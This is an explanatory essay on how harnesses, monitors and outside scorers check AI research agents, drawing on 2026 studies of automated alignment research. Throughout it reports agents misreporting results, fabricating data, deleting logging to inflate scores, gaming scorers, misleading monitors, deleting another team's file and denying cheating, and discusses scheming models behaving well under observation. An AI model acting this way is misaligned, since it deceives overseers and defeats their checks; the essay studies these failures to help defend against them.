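Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, cites a study of 800 agent runs in which the most frequent failure was to identify a flaw and then report the conclusion unchanged. This happened in 82.5% of the analyses. The last check is therefore a rule in the harness that blocks the report until every recorded objection is resolved. The agent must either repair the fault and pass the check again, or obtain a written waiver from a named person.

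In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) measured how much the blocking itself contributes. Their agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, but the catalogue's software silently returned wrong counts, for example by ignoring one of the conditions. The harness used extra queries to check each count, since the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total without that condition. The table gives the average share of wrong answers across seven open models.

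| What the harness did | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Advised caution, without running the check | 73.3% |
| Warned the agent that the count had failed the check | 70.1% |
| Gave the warning and allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
| Withheld the failed count | 1.7% |

For three GPT-5.6 models, withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. The agents mostly avoided errors by giving no count, so the check did not help them find the right one. It was designed for these faults, and on new kinds of fault wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

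A model judge that can block counts needs evidence to base its decisions on. When the judge didn't see the results of the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6.1% when it did.

This may explain why other mandatory checks have achieved less. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of making seven coding models check their work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish without identifying a fault raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 points and cost at least 60% more than no check. A separate critic that could run its own tests raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost 13% to 25% more than no check. On a second benchmark, which tests software repairs, the two approaches gave similar gains, but the critic was again much cheaper.

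In *Vestrum* (2026), a check that could stop the agent once per session acted only once and changed nothing. Making a check mandatory also adds little if agents already use it. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) compared a voluntary safety checker with a compulsory one on simulated power grids. For a Claude Haiku model, unsafe actions numbered 10 out of 164 with the voluntary checker and 12 with the compulsory one. For a Claude Sonnet model, they numbered 11 and 14. Almost all of these actions had passed the checker, so its limits mattered more than whether agents had to use it.

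A strict rule also blocks correct work. Zhou planted 65 defects in new analysis tools. Automatic checks stopped 18 of them, and a reviewing model from another company stopped 46 of the remaining 47. But the reviewer rejected 40 of 69 correct changes.

*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces each reported number to the logs and scans the code for signs of invented data. The program blocked five of seven defective projects, one of them for the wrong reason, and two of nine sound ones. It missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size. Yang and colleagues recommend sending most of the doubtful numbers to a reviewer instead of automatically blocking the project.

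The agent also needs permission to report failure when it can't resolve an objection. In another study that Zhou cites, models received tasks with missing or insufficient data. They used made-up data without disclosing it in 20.6% of runs when they were not allowed to report failure, and in 3.2% when they were.

### What the agent can do, and what others must impose

An agent can carry out most of these checks, but it shouldn't also decide whether they took place. The table is a suggested division of the work, and no study has tested it as a whole.

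| Check | The agent's part | What the harness or a person must impose |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted range | Writes the range and the reasons for it | The harness saves it before the run, and a person approves it |
| Completion list | Drafts the list from the plan | The harness compares it with the saved files |
| Known-answer test | Runs the component | A person or another model supplies the answers |
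| Controls | Builds and runs them | The harness holds back the main run until they pass |
| Counts | Explains any losses | The harness counts calls, unparsed replies and dropped cases |
| Tracing by hand | Reads each case and records the correct answer | The harness draws the sample, and a person reads some of it |
| Reimplementation | A second agent writes the code | The harness hides the first version |
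| Blocked report | Answers each objection | The harness blocks the report, and only a person can grant a waiver |

Human review matters most for judging whether the question and the measure make sense. The system in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) hides the final estimates until a researcher has approved the method, so the researcher can't choose a method based on the result it gives.

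A required output is a stronger check than an instruction to "be careful" because the harness can test the output but not whether the agent was careful. For the prompt comparison, the harness can test whether a file contains 20 reply numbers, each with the ending of the reply, the correct answer and the answer the script recorded. The agent has to open B's replies to fill in that file.

Agents may skip a requested output if nothing enforces it. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), the task required agents to write a hypothesis at the top of every code cell. GPT-6 Luna did so in 85% of its cells, but Mistral Large 4 in only 5 of 3,746.

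Telling a model what its checks are for can also help. Cao and colleagues told Codex that it would be called back to a failed program only if its checks caught the failure. The share of failures its checks missed then fell from 69% to 6% in one game, and from 95% to zero in a set of office-style tasks. Checks written by three open models still missed at least 84%.

Agents can also fake a required output, as Codex did with the video. Zhou cites an agent that could modify its own code and got a perfect score by removing the logging that researchers used to count its fake tool calls. Agents therefore must not be able to change the code that enforces the checks.

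Someone also has to check that this code runs. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a script meant to enforce the project's written predictions. Nobody had connected it to the project, and there is no evidence that it ever ran. A simple test is to submit a report with an open objection and see whether the harness rejects it.

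## Can an outside score stand in for the agent's own checking?

Suppose a bug in an agent's training code makes a new method work badly. If the agent also writes the code that measures the result, a second bug there can hide the first and put a false number in the report. If a separate program that the agent can't change tests the trained model, the first bug only leads to a low score, and the agent tries something else. With an outside score, many implementation errors therefore lead the agent to miss a promising method rather than report a false result, even if it never notices the error.

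An outside score best replaces the agent's own checking when the score is the goal itself. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose solutions and a program outside their control scores them. In six days of October 2026, the system improved on four published results in quantum information for about $180 in model costs. One of the improvements was a circuit with 44 gates in 6 layers, while the best earlier circuits had 44 gates in 8 layers or 45 in 7. Anyone can count the gates and simulate the circuit, so it hardly matters how carefully the agent worked.

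### Ten failures with a benchmark

Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, seldom has a goal that a program can check exactly, but some of it has benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported how well agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. For each kind, the agents tried to improve the score on three to five benchmarks. There was also a further test that the agents never saw.

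| Failure | What the model does | What the hidden test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer to agree with the user | New questions, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | An unseen kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | The model works as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | Unseen text-adventure games |
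| Deception | States what it privately knows is false | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | A regulation left out of the benchmarks |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Choices between reward and ethics in games |
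| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Four agents first survey the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard, chooses a method and describes it in a short paper, which it can't change once results come in. One monitor reads the code and blocks methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers. A second monitor rejects code that differs materially from the paper. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it. The next round starts in a fresh session with a file of notes on what the agent has tried.

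The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which penalises a method for neglecting one of them. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%.

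According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden test to pick one of the leading methods for each failure, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the Petri audits, in which one model invents new scenarios and questions another over several turns.

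### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

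The comparison between humans and agents was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing a score and could not revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after methods that damaged the model's general abilities were excluded, so there is little to compare the agents' results with.

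A fairer comparison used agents on both sides. Thirty runs started from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that an experienced researcher's choice of direction adds little once someone has built the benchmarks. It doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature.

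An earlier Anthropic study, led by Jiaxin Wen, examined how a weaker model can train a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as preparation for supervising models smarter than people. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability that the training recovered. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days, while human researchers reached 23% in seven, according to Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026). The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of $18,000. But calculating the score requires knowing how well the strong model performs when trained on correct answers, and it's possible that nobody has those answers when the model is smarter than its supervisors.

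### Raising the number without reaching the goal

Suppose an agent has to improve prompt B from the earlier example, and the faulty extractor is the official scorer. If the agent adds an instruction to end with the number alone, B's score rises from 57.6% to 72%, which closes about a third of the gap to a perfect score, but the number of correct answers stays the same. The agent hasn't cheated, and it may not know why the score rose.

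Using several benchmarks makes this less likely, because one change rarely exploits the quirks of all of them. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve the score on a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Several benchmarks together can still rank methods wrongly. In two extra runs where the agents could use only unusual methods, they scored at least as well as in ordinary runs, but in the Petri audits the unusual method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

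A score also misses whatever nobody measures, or measures too coarsely. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points counted as clear. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every one passed. If the methods did no harm, ten drops out of ten would be about as likely as ten tails in a row, or one in 1,024, though this is only a rough guide because some of the runs share a target model. Chen and colleagues say that the check can rule out a collapse in these abilities but not a smaller decline.

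A test also loses much of its value as an independent check once agents optimize for it. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score itself, so the audit could not serve as a separate test, as it had for the small models.

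### How often do agents cheat?

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

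This rate is probably a minimum, because a model did the detecting. In HackBench, a test from Meta described in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), models must find the exact commands with which a research agent cheated. The logs average 264 commands, and typically only one is a cheat. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 of 64.88 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8, which reviewed the suspected cases for Chen and colleagues, scored below 53. That review was easier than HackBench, because the model only had to confirm that an attempt involved cheating and could also read the agent's reasoning.

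How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from a test in which agents do ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary, as when an agent freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

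| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates may not carry over to research, where an honest attempt often fails. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign that such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder.

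Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. This is a concern for Chen and colleagues' design, in which agents post their results and code to a shared forum. The forum seems to help, since removing it in one run on sycophancy reduced the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. Their monitor approves the code before anything is scored, which may have kept most cheats off the forum.

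### When the scorer is wrong

Agents in the Infinity Machine gamed a lenient scorer four times, usually within a single round. In one task, they reduced a model's official size without making it meaningfully smaller. In another, a formula for partial credit ranked an unconfirmed result above a confirmed one. The other two came from a search for planets, where the scorer gave credit for doubtful signals and, after Ganesan repaired it, did so again in a different way. Across the system's first fourteen problems, 39 of 104 runs beat the solution they started from, and eight of those owed some or all of their gain to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

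In two of the four incidents, the agents' own reports described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. One group of agents listed it when asked about risks for reviewers, and another agent wrote its intention in its notebook. Reading the notes can therefore catch some gaming with little effort, but this depends on the agent being honest. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Ganesan also did not search the logs systematically, so other incidents may have gone unnoticed.

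Keeping part of the test hidden and trying each scorer on cases with known answers worked better, in Ganesan's experience. But these precautions missed a silent error when an agent wrote the scorer. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. The scorer passed its known-answer test because that test didn't check whether better solutions got higher scores. An auditing agent and an independent checker also missed the error. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two figures for the record disagreed, but didn't find out why.

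No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the error did no harm. If one had, the system would have treated the solution as a step backwards and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, but cancelled that run before any agent started.

### Research that people can't easily judge

A person who knows that fewer comparisons are better can see that the sorting score is backwards. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, are concerned with safety research in which nobody can recognise the error so easily. Their argument has four premises:

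1. The purpose of automated alignment research is to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Developers would use the estimate to decide whether to deploy it.
2. Making the estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers don't notice.
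3. These errors will be harder to find in agents' work than in people's.
4. In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. Here the later result could be the release of a dangerous model.

They conclude that agents could produce a convincing but false case that a model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

One task behind the second premise is deciding what a test result implies about behaviour that nobody can safely test. Another is combining evidence, where the overall estimate can be badly wrong even if every paper is correct. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, a risk of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper,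 which would leave a risk of about 33%.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the third premise. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce more work than people can read, and might eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

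Of these reasons, the one about shared mistakes is well supported. For instance, 15 of 16 Claude sessions chose the same faulty crystal. The claim about training on approval is more speculative, and how much it matters depends on how developers train research agents. An agent rewarded by tests that run code has less to gain from persuading a reviewer, though it may learn to exploit the tests. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current agents' work are still fairly easy to catch.

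The fourth premise is strongest if a single release could be catastrophic. Developers can get some feedback by releasing a model in stages and watching how it behaves, but this helps only if early misbehaviour is visible and limited. A scheming model would have a reason to behave well while people were watching.

The success on ten measurable failures doesn't refute the argument. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark could judge the fixes, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their results count against broader pessimism, since improving the benchmark scores also changed how the models behaved in new scenarios and at larger sizes. But the audits are stand-ins too, and whether a better audit score means a safer deployed model is the kind of question that Bowkis and colleagues say people judge badly.

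Two proposed tests would measure the problem without a dangerous model. Researchers could give agents questions that people have answered since the agents' training ended, then compare the agents' conclusions with those people's. They could also choose tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and see which review methods help non-experts find the errors.
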